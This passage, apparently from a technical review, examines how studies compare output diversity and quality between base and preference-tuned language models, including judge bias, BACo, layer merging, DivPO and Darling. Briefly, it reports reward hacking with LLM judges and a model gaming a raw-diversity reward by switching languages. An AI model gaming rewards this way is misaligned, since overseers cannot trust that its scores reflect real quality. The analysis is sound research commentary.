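Suppose a base model writes ten different stories with quality scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. A tuned model writes ten stories that all score between 0.7 and 0.9, but they are four distinct stories in two or three versions each.

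| Lowest score accepted | Distinct stories, base model | Distinct stories, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

Quality thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 would lead to opposite conclusions from the same twenty stories. The base model also comes out ahead at the highest thresholds, because the quality of its stories varies more.

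West and Potts ran poetry contests, which act as a very strict quality filter, because people usually judge art by its best examples, not its average ones. The base model had the worst median rank for preference, yet it won one of the four contests, where chance would give each of the three models about 1.3 wins. Its typical poem was clearly behind, but four contests are too few to tell whether its best poems were also behind.

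Shypula and colleagues changed their filter in two further experiments. For programs, they accepted only functions that return a list of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers, and they stated this requirement in the prompt. For prose, they used ten prompts each for creative writing, argumentative writing and brainstorming, and scored the outputs in two ways. The soft score is the weighted score from their main story experiment. The hard score gives a pair of outputs 1 if its dissimilarity and quality are both above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

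The table gives effect sizes, meaning the average difference between two groups of models divided by its typical spread. A positive number means the tuned models (in the last column, the preference-tuned ones) had higher effective diversity.

| Task | Filter | Base against tuned | SFT against preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Runs and returns something | 1.34 | 0.77 |
| Programs | Returns a short list of whole numbers | 1.27 | 1.04 |
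| Creative writing | Soft | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Creative writing | Hard | 1.67 | 0.58 |
| Argumentative writing | Soft | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Argumentative writing | Hard | 1.69 | 0.41 |
| Brainstorming | Soft | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Brainstorming | Hard | 0.86 | −0.02 |

The tuned models lead the base models in every row, and each of those leads is statistically significant. The only difference that changes sign is the one between SFT and preference tuning on brainstorming, and it isn't significant in either direction. This is decent evidence that the tuned models' lead doesn't depend on one particular filter.

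This evidence is weaker than it looks. The "tuned" group pools models trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show whether the most heavily tuned models alone would beat the base models. The team also tried only one cut-off for prose, 0.5.

As printed, the hard rule checks the quality of only one of the two outputs in a pair, although the text above it says that both must be valid. If a fifth of a base model's stories are good and all its stories differ from one another, the printed rule accepts 20% of its pairs, while a rule that checked both stories would accept 4%. This may be a misprint. If the software made the same mistake, it helped the base models, which still lost the comparison.

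A fuller test would count the distinct acceptable outputs at every cut-off, as in the invented table. Researchers who have stored a score for each output could do this without generating new samples. Readers could then choose the cut-off that suits their purpose.

If "acceptable" means better than the average of the outputs being compared, the bar depends on which models are included. Pooling stories from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with stories from its PPO-tuned version gives an average quality of about 61 out of 100. Pooling them with stories from the SFT-only version gives about 45. A base story that scores 50 would therefore fail in the first comparison and pass in the second.

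Head-to-head judging is an even stricter filter. Karouzos and colleagues found that the final Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of their story comparisons with the Olmo 3 base model. If a story had to beat a rival model's story to be accepted, at most 3% of the base model's stories would pass, or an average of about half a story in a set of 16. That would usually leave no pairs for measuring diversity.

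### Relevance makes answers alike

Filtering out off-topic text, which hardly anyone objects to, lowers measured diversity by itself, because answers to the same question share a subject.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, give an idea of how much. They drew 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended queries from each model, using temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and report detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's responses to one query was above 0.8. Responses paired at random from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. (These figures are close to the ones invented for the lighthouse example.)

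Jiang and colleagues take the high figure as a sign that models repeat themselves. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that responses to unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison, and that much of the measured similarity arises because the responses answer the same prompt. They also point out that Jiang's study has no human baseline. They don't claim to have settled whether the effect is real.

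The same gap affects comparisons between base and tuned models. If a filter cuts a base model's embedding distance from 0.5 to 0.25, part of the drop occurs because on-topic answers are more alike. A tuned model's distance of 0.2 might be close to normal for acceptable answers or much too low. A researcher could find out by collecting acceptable human answers to the same prompts and measuring how much they differ.

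### Counting quality once or twice

The soft score that Shypula and colleagues use for prose counts quality twice, once for each output in a pair. Multiplying the averages they report gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The table does this for stories with the instruction alone. The "once" column is quality × dissimilarity, and the "twice" column is quality × quality × dissimilarity. Both columns are approximate and don't appear in the paper. All figures are out of 100.

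| Model | Quality | Dissimilarity | Quality once | Quality twice | Paper's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 22.5 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT only | 58.6 | 60.2 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after PPO | 90.7 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 20.4 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 33.6 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B, SFT only | 68.3 | 56.8 | 38.8 | 26.5 | 22.8 |
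| Tulu 3 70B after PPO | 92.0 | 21.2 | 19.5 | 17.9 | 16.0 |

At 8 billion parameters, the PPO and base models tie when quality is counted once, but the PPO model leads by nearly three to one when quality is counted twice. At 70 billion parameters, the base model is far ahead when quality is counted once and only slightly ahead when it is counted twice.

The 8B PPO model has a smaller lead in the paper's own scores, about two to one. These scores differ from the "twice" column because the team weighted each pair of stories separately and then averaged the results, which isn't the same as multiplying the averages. If a base model's stories average 0.1 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, squaring first and then averaging gives 0.13, while averaging first and then squaring gives 0.09. A model that does well on some prompts and badly on others therefore scores higher when each pair is weighted separately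 than it does in the table.

One can also let quality count by any amount, by raising it to a power $a$. The base and tuned models tie when

$$a = \frac{\ln(d_b/d_t)}{\ln(q_t/q_b)}$$

where $d$ is average dissimilarity, $q$ is average quality, and the subscripts mark the base and the tuned model. Any power above this value puts the tuned model ahead. For the PPO models, the tie comes at 1.0 for the 8B pair and 2.1 for the 70B pair. For the SFT models it comes at about 0.25 and 0.27.

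The SFT models' stories were nearly as varied as the base models' stories and considerably better, so the SFT models rank above the base models with almost any weight on quality. The PPO models' stories scored much higher on quality but had far less measured variety, so whether the PPO models rank above the base models depends on how much weight quality gets relative to variety.

A score on pairs should count quality twice, once for each draft, because a reader has a real choice between two drafts only if both are usable.

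Counting quality once, by averaging the two qualities in a pair, would also reward failures. If a model always writes the same good story, its score is 0. If half of its samples are then replaced with unrelated junk that has no quality and a dissimilarity of 0.9 to everything, about half of the pairs contain one story and one piece of junk. Each of these pairs gets half credit, so the score rises to roughly 0.23. This is a milder form of the fault in the team's pairwise formula for programs, which counts a working program and a crash as different.

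The square root of the product of the two qualities avoids this, because one worthless output makes the product zero. It also gives two stories of quality 0.5 a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.25. This version and the paper's formula give identical scores if quality is pass or fail, and differ only when some outputs are of intermediate quality.

The choice between once and twice depends on how much a half-good story is worth. It is probably not worth much to a reader who gets two unsorted drafts, and for that reader the paper's formula seems about right. A novelist looking for premises to rewrite might value it far more, since she will throw away the prose and keep the idea.

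The result also depends on where the quality scale starts. Shypula and colleagues' creative writing rubric scores six criteria from 1 to 10 and divides the total by 60, so the worst possible page scores 0.1. If the averages in the table come from this scale, they can be rescaled so that the worst page scores 0. At 8 billion parameters, counting quality once then puts the PPO model ahead by 22.3 to 17.2, where the two had been level. At 70 billion, counting it twice puts the PPO model ahead by 17.6 to 15.7, where the base model had been in front. Since a shift of a tenth of the scale changes the winner, the 70B results are best treated as a draw.

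### A judge with the same taste

A more serious objection is that the judge scoring quality may favor the kind of writing the tuned model was trained to produce. Preference tuning teaches a model to write what annotators or reward models like. If the judge in a diversity study likes the same things, the tuned model's high quality scores partly reflect its training, and some of the base model's "failures" may be decent writing in a style the judge doesn't favor.

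The creative-writing rubric shows how this could happen without any hidden bias. One criterion covers spelling, grammar, paragraphing and formatting. Another covers plot logic, listing a hook, a conflict, a first crisis, rising and falling action, and a resolution. A finished, conventional story of some length can satisfy both, but a vignette or a story in fragments can't. Only one of the six criteria covers creativity, and it covers credibility as well as originality.

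Suppose a strange, fragmentary story gets 6 for readability, 9 for relevance, 9 for narrative elements, 5 for presentation, 3 for plot and 10 for creativity. Its total is 42 out of 60, or 0.70. A competent, predictable story that gets 9, 9, 7, 10, 9 and 4 on the same criteria totals 48, or 0.80. Because the score multiplies the two stories' qualities, a pair of strange stories gets a weight of 0.49 and a pair of predictable ones 0.64. The strange pair would need to be about 30% more dissimilar to count as much.

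The similarity rubric also matters. It is based on whether two responses share themes, ideas, narrative elements or emotional content. Two stories with the same theme but quite different voices would count as similar, so any stylistic variety in a base model's responses would go mostly uncounted.

Shypula and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues also used the same judge for their story comparisons, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1 mini, so their agreement that tuned models write better stories isn't independent confirmation. Olmo 3 Instruct is tied even more closely to this judge, because its SFT data includes answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and its DPO data includes pairs in which a GPT model chose the better answer.

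The Think version of Olmo 3 is a partial control, because neither of its two teachers was an OpenAI model and its stories still won nearly every comparison. Bias towards one family of models therefore can't be the whole explanation. A general bias towards polish, which all these teachers might share, remains possible.

The judge did not favor every tuned model, either. Shypula and colleagues also tested the chat models that Meta itself tuned from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, using two sizes of each and three kinds of prompt. The base model had the higher weighted story score in ten of the twelve comparisons. When the prompt included two examples and a request for reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 5.2 and its base model scored 17.8.

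The tuned models' overall lead on stories therefore comes from the Tulu models. A missing chat template may have handicapped Meta's models, as their low quality scores suggest. Still, some widely used tuned models did not beat base models on effective diversity.

Reward models raise the same problem more directly. Wang and colleagues measured quality with one, and developers train these models on the same kind of judgement used in preference tuning. Shypula and colleagues acknowledge a related risk with LLM judges, reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without writing anything better. They give this as one reason to prefer tests on code.

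### When readers disagree

Using a single quality score assumes that there is one right opinion of an output. Jiang and colleagues tested this assumption for open-ended queries. They collected 31,250 human judgements, from 25 people on each of 1,250 examples, as either absolute ratings or choices between two responses. On average, the annotators disagreed a good deal about which response was better.

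They then compared the human ratings with scores from language models, reward models and LLM judges. The automatic scores matched the human ratings less well on responses that divided the annotators, even though those responses were of comparable overall quality. Schaeffer and colleagues' objections concern the evidence that outputs are similar to one another, so they don't apply to this finding.

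How the filter combines readers' ratings matters for base models because unusual writing is likely to divide readers. Suppose 25 people rate a poem from 1 to 5, and ten give it a 5 while fifteen give it a 1, for an average of 2.6. A filter that requires an average of 3 rejects it, along with a poem that everyone finds slightly dull. A filter that accepts any poem rated 4 or higher by at least a quarter of readers keeps the first poem and rejects the second.

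The second filter suits a publisher with many readers or a website that recommends different things to different people. It would probably pass more of a base model's outputs, though no comparison of base and tuned models cited here has used it. Jiang and colleagues' finding shows that automatic judges are least reliable on the kind of output where the two sides of this debate differ most, but it doesn't show that the judges underrate base models in particular.

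### Other judges and no judge

Replacing the LLM judge with people removes one source of bias, but people may share the LLM's taste. The readers in West and Potts's contests also tended to prefer pleasant poems to original ones. A filter built from such preferences will favour models tuned on them, which is fair if the question is what most people like.

In the same contests, the base model won every time on originality but only once on preference, so readers can evidently recognise a quality they don't enjoy. A diversity study could therefore filter poems by asking readers whether each one is a competent response to the prompt, not whether they like it.

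A cheaper check is to score the same outputs with a second judge from another developer. This judge should come from a family that supplied neither training answers nor preference labels to any model in the comparison. If the ranking of base and tuned models changes, the original result depended heavily on the filter. If it doesn't, the judges could still be agreeing because of a bias common to all language models, so a small set of human ratings remains useful.

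Programs can be checked without relying on taste. With the instruction alone, 11.9% of the 8B base model's programs were valid, compared with 38.3% for Tulu 3 after PPO. The test sounds undemanding, but it rejected most of the tuned model's programs. Some of these rejections may have occurred because the prompts ask for a function that prints its result, while the test looks for a returned value.

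However, the 8B base model's published score for effective diversity on these programs is 16.0 out of 100, although only 11.9% of its programs are valid. The number of distinct valid programs can't exceed the number of valid ones, so the score can't be the count that the paper describes as its measure for most experiments. The pairwise formula could produce it, and if the team used that formula, failed programs raised the scores of both the base and the tuned models.

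The validity rates allow a rougher comparison without the formula. In 32 samples, the base model produces about 3.8 valid programs on average, and the tuned model produces about 12.2. Even if the base model never repeated itself, the tuned model would produce more distinct valid programs as long as at least a third of its valid ones did different things.

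## Do base models hold usable variety that tuned models lack?

When few of a base model's outputs are acceptable, it is hard to judge the model's variety from those outputs alone. Researchers can instead mix some of the base model back into its tuned counterpart and measure the mixture's diversity and quality. If the base model's extra variety were only noise, mixing it in would raise diversity and lower quality together. If the mixture is more varied than the tuned model at the same quality, some of that variety was usable.

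This test needs a quality score that drops when samples fail, because otherwise noise would count as variety gained without any loss of quality. The mixture also has to beat the tuned model run at higher temperatures, since raising the temperature also gives more variety.

### Switching models between words

Wang and colleagues, who call their method Base-Aligned Collaboration (BACo), tried several rules for choosing which model writes each word. The simplest picks the base model when that model is unsure what comes next:

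$$\max_{y} P_{\text{base}}(y \mid \text{text so far}) < \gamma$$

Suppose the threshold $\gamma$ is 0.3 and a story needs a name for its hero. If the base model gives no name more than 10%, it picks the name. If the text then reaches "golden" and the base model gives "retriever" 95%, the tuned model takes over. The best rule hands punctuation and formatting to the tuned model first and applies the threshold to everything else. (The paper's appendix words this rule differently, so that every ordinary word would go to the base model whatever the threshold. The version in the main text is the one that makes sense.)

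The tuned model also always writes the first token, and the text can stop only where the tuned model's most likely next token is the end marker. These precautions should prevent many of the usual base model failures, such as continuing the prompt or running on, but one of ten sampled jokes still ended after "Here's one for ya."

The Llama 3 8B base model starts out 3.15 times as diverse as its tuned version, measured by the number of distinct meanings. The tuned version's reward is 5.95 times as high, but that ratio is only rough because the reward scale's zero is arbitrary.

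The table shows coverage, the area under a method's curve of diversity against quality, on the NoveltyBench prompts. The last column uses only diversity scores meant to capture meaning. Nudging is an earlier method in which the base model writes and the tuned model inserts some of the tokens.

| Method | Coverage, all scores | Coverage, meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, temperature varied | 0.142 | 0.142 |
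| Tuned model, temperature varied | 0.200 | 0.128 |
| Nudging | 0.176 | 0.161 |
| Two tuned models, switching | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Base and tuned, switching at random | 0.451 | 0.409 |
| Base and tuned, best rule | 0.474 | 0.452 |

Switching between two tuned models gained almost nothing, so switching alone can't explain the result. Random switching between a base and a tuned model did nearly as well as the best rule, which suggests that most of the gain comes from including the base model. Wang and colleagues attribute random switching's gains mainly to surface wording, but its coverage on the meaning scores is still about three times the tuned model's.

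BACo's average coverage over three datasets was 0.403, 54% higher than Nudging's 0.261. The paper's headline gain of 21.3% evidently comes from combining the scores differently.

Other results are weaker. With OLMo 2 7B, BACo's coverage was 0.236, against 0.209 for the tuned model and 0.281 for Nudging. Since Nudging also combines a base model with a tuned one, this is stronger evidence against BACo's particular rule than against combining the two. When the models had to finish a story, BACo's coverage on the meaning scores was 0.174, below Nudging's 0.194, and the tuned model supplied 41.2% of the best trade-offs on those scores, compared with BACo's 24.2%. One of the two quality scores measures how predictable a text is to the tuned model itself, which may have lowered the scores of unusual stories.

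BACo was also more diverse than the tuned model at equal accuracy on GSM8K maths problems and on IFEval's checkable instructions. But the team measured diversity across all the maths solutions, so some of the extra variety may come from incorrect ones.

### What four readers saw

Wang and colleagues had four computer science students compare BACo with the tuned Llama 3 model on 20 prompts from each of two datasets, with three outputs per method. The team chose settings at which a reward model scored the two almost equally, 5.85 for BACo and 5.93 for the tuned model.

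| Judgement | NoveltyBench: BACo | NoveltyBench: tuned | WildChat: BACo | WildChat: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 5 | 4.04 | 2.83 | 3.83 | 3.44 |
| More diverse set | 79.0% | 21.0% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Most creative output | 79.6% | 20.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |

The students saw a difference in quality that the reward model's scores did not show. In one printed example, the tuned model, running at temperature 1.45, was asked for an email inviting a boyfriend in Munich to visit Corfu. Two of its three emails begin well and then turn into strings of unrelated words. The reward model evidently penalized such text too lightly, so the automatic comparisons may understate BACo's advantage over a tuned model at high temperature.

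The diversity votes are less informative. The students had instructions to choose the other set as more diverse if one was too garbled to judge, so these votes partly repeat the quality ratings. The students also agreed little on diversity (a kappa of 0.268, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The study shows that adding a base model is a better source of variety than raising the tuned model's temperature to a level few people would use, but the students never compared BACo with the tuned model at an ordinary temperature. In the team's first experiment, the tuned model averaged 7.62 on the same reward model at its default settings. The prompts were different, but BACo's score of 5.85 suggests that its variety came with some loss of quality.

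### Joining the layers of two models

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Post-training changes the weights in those layers but not their number, so Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, could build new models by taking layers 1 to $i$ from a tuned model and the rest from its base model. This needs no training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than either parent. They tried every possible $i$ for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28.

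Each model wrote ten outputs for each of 500 inputs on four tasks: translation from Japanese, summarising, stories and dialogue. Almost every merged model had a higher embedding distance than its tuned parent. Depending on the task and model, the merged models at 2 to 25 of the possible values of $i$ also had more varied wording than both parents.

The figure of 25 comes from Llama 2's stories, and the team did not score the quality of stories or dialogue. Joining layers from two models could damage the output, and damaged text has varied wording, so this result alone can't show whether the variety is inventiveness or noise. A reversed version of the experiment partly addresses this concern. Models with the base layers first and the tuned layers last had less varied wording than the original merges at most values of $i$, and sometimes less than the tuned parent, so damage from joining layers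 doesn't always raise diversity.

For translation and summarising, the team scored quality by comparing outputs with reference texts. They then plotted diversity against quality, measured the area each method's points covered, and compared the merged models with both parents at eleven temperatures from 0 to 2. The table shows the results for embedding distance, in thousandths.

| Model and task | Merged | Base, temperature varied | Tuned, temperature varied |
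|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, translation | 17.6 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama 2, summarising | 10.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5, translation | 11.5 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, summarising | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0 |

Merging more than doubled the area for Llama 2. For Qwen2.5, merging did no better than the base model alone, and the tuned model did badly on both tasks. Sumita and colleagues think this is because they gave every model plain text without the chat template, which would also make the tuned model a weak baseline for judging the merged ones.

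No merged model in the paper clearly beats both of its parents on diversity and quality at once. In Llama 2, quality mostly rose towards the tuned model's level as more tuned layers were added, so a user still has to trade diversity against quality, though merging gives a better trade-off than changing the temperature. The study also measures quality only on the two tasks where variety is least useful. All correct translations of a sentence mean nearly the same thing, for example, so a wide spread of meanings there is more likely to be a fault, as the team acknowledges.

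### Does quality require the narrowing?

In theory, tuning can raise quality without making the good outputs more alike. With the KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal tuned model $\pi^*$ gives two outputs probabilities in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(R_1-R_2)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference tuning and $R$ is the reward. If two outputs have the same reward, their ratio doesn't change. But with $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Kirk and colleagues' summarising study, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the favoured output 7.4 times more likely relative to the other. Reward models rarely give two good stories exactly the same number, so trivial preferences can cause a severe narrowing.

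To avoid this, *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how DPO chooses its training pairs. Ordinary DPO, as run in the paper, pairs the output with the highest reward against the one with the lowest. The paper's method, DivPO, prefers the most unusual output among those with reward close to the highest, and rejects the least unusual among those close to the lowest. A setting $\rho$ fixes how wide the two groups are, and at $\rho=0$ DivPO is the same as DPO.

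In one experiment, models made up 10,000 people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a strict format that a program could check. The team reported the number of distinct values per valid output, averaged over the three fields. The last column shows this number multiplied by the share of outputs that were valid, which gives distinct values per output drawn. "Online" means the model generated new training examples throughout training.

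| Model | Valid outputs | Distinct values per valid output | Distinct values per output drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (the starting model) | 45.5% | 24.1% | 11.0% |
| DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Online DPO | 100.0% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Online DivPO | 99.8% | 54.1% | 54.0% |

DPO seems to reduce diversity when only valid outputs are counted, but it nearly doubles the number of distinct values per attempt because many more attempts succeed. Online DPO does worse on both measures, and DivPO does best on both by a wide margin, with almost no failures. The 45.6% diversity gain over online DPO that the paper reports for DivPO is a difference in percentage points; the ratio is more than six to one. The validity check covers only the format, so an invented city would pass, although a reward model scored the DivPO outputs about as highly as the rest. For comparison, GPT-4o produced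 38 different occupations in 10,000 attempts.

On a second task, listing five words for a story with a given title, DivPO at $\rho=30\%$ was 74.6% more diverse than DPO, with 6.4% lower quality, and it beat the starting model on both measures. The gains were smaller when the starting model wrote whole stories from each method's word lists. At the same $\rho$, stories from DivPO's lists contained 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's lists, and their reward was about 2% lower. No value of $\rho$ gave stories with both more distinct words and a higher reward than those from the starting model's own lists.

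Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, built variety into the reward. Their method, Darling, extends GRPO. A classifier decides which answers to a prompt mean the same thing, and each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it, so an unusual answer with zero quality gets no reward. Suppose two of four jokes make the same pun and each has a quality of 0.9, while a third joke is unlike the rest and has a quality of 0.7. Each pun gets 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, while the third joke gets the full 0.7.

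The table compares the methods by win rate against a reference model, as judged by GPT-4o, and by the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

| Starting model | Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | none | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| | Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | none | 44.6% | 2.95 |
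| | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Training for quality alone cut the smaller model's distinct answers by more than half. Darling kept them all and also produced better answers. Its classifier and NoveltyBench's were trained on the same human labels, so the diversity figures may overstate Darling's advantage. In one example, a user asks for a single place to buy a wallet, with no explanation. Before Darling training, the 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. Afterward, it names three shops in four answers, but adds a paragraph of reasons to each despite the user's instruction.

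These gains came from models that had already been post-trained, with no base model involved. The tuned models must therefore have kept much of this variety at low probability, and further training made it likely again. It may be more accurate to say that tuned models suppress this variety than that they lack it.

The maths experiments did start from base models, and pass@k credits only correct answers. The table gives averages over four competitions for Qwen3 4B.

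| Model | Solved with 1 sample | Solved within 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| GRPO, rewarding unusual word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Darling | 26.9% | 61.0% |

On two of the four competitions, the GRPO model scored slightly lower than the base model at 128 samples, much as in Yue and colleagues' results. Darling beat the base model on all four, by 3 to 15 points. Darling's result is the strongest evidence that a model can gain accuracy without losing variety.

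In the third row, the reward counts raw variety. Li and colleagues found that the model trained on it often earned the reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was, failures that raw diversity scores count as variety.

### Would a higher temperature do the same?

A base model usually spreads its probability more widely than its tuned counterpart, so adding it to a mixture also adds randomness. That randomness alone could produce the gains, even if the base model's outputs contain no better ideas.

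Temperature is a crude way to add randomness. Suppose a tuned model gives one good name a probability of 97% and another good name 2%, and splits the remaining 1% evenly among 1,000 unsuitable tokens. At temperature 1.5, the second name rises only to 5%, while the unsuitable tokens together rise to 31%. A base model that gives each name 49.5% produces both equally often and leaves only 1% for unsuitable tokens.

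But temperature can be combined with a filter such as min-p sampling, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. In this example, min-p would remove all the junk. Wang and colleagues compared BACo with min-p on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, at settings that gave equal average reward. With BACo, 15% of the compared pairs of outputs had a similarity below 0.6, against 8% with min-p.

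Several studies gave the competing models higher temperatures too.

| Study | Temperature control | Did the gain survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Base and tuned models at several temperatures | Yes on short prompts and chat, less clearly on stories |
| Sumita and colleagues | Both parents, 0 to 2 | Yes for Llama 2; for Qwen2.5, no gain in meaning over the base model |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Starting model at several temperatures | Yes on imaginary people and word lists |
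| Li and colleagues | Chat models before and after training, 0.2 to 1.2 | Yes |

The sweep by Li and colleagues stops at temperature 1.2, which is low for a test of this explanation, and covers the chat models but not the maths ones. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), which restores selected layers of a tuned model to their pretrained state, still found gains in diversity, with little change in quality, when every model ran at temperature 1.5. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise reports a better trade-off across temperatures for a modified kind of fine-tuning, and a second LLM judge, GPT-5.4, ranked the models' story diversity in the same order.

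Temperature accounts for some of what these methods achieve. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which fine-tunes models to cover more solutions, also ran the original model at 12 temperatures on the HumanEval+ programming problems. That model's score for 100 or more attempts peaked at 91.0% at temperature 2.6, five points behind the fine-tuned model. Raising the temperature solved more problems, but the programs that passed varied much less in structure than the fine-tuned model's, with an average distance of 0.175 against 0.264.

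*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared an OLMo model's continuations of passages from the training text with the real continuations. At temperature 1.9, the model's continuations had about the same entropy as the real ones, but fewer of them resembled the real ones, and they were less plausible according to a separate language model.

None of this fully isolates what the base model contributes in BACo. BACo adds randomness only where the base model is uncertain, whereas an ordinary temperature setting adds it at every word. A closer control would raise the tuned model's temperature only at the words that BACo draws from the base model. If that worked as well as BACo, the base model would be contributing flatter probabilities rather than different ideas.
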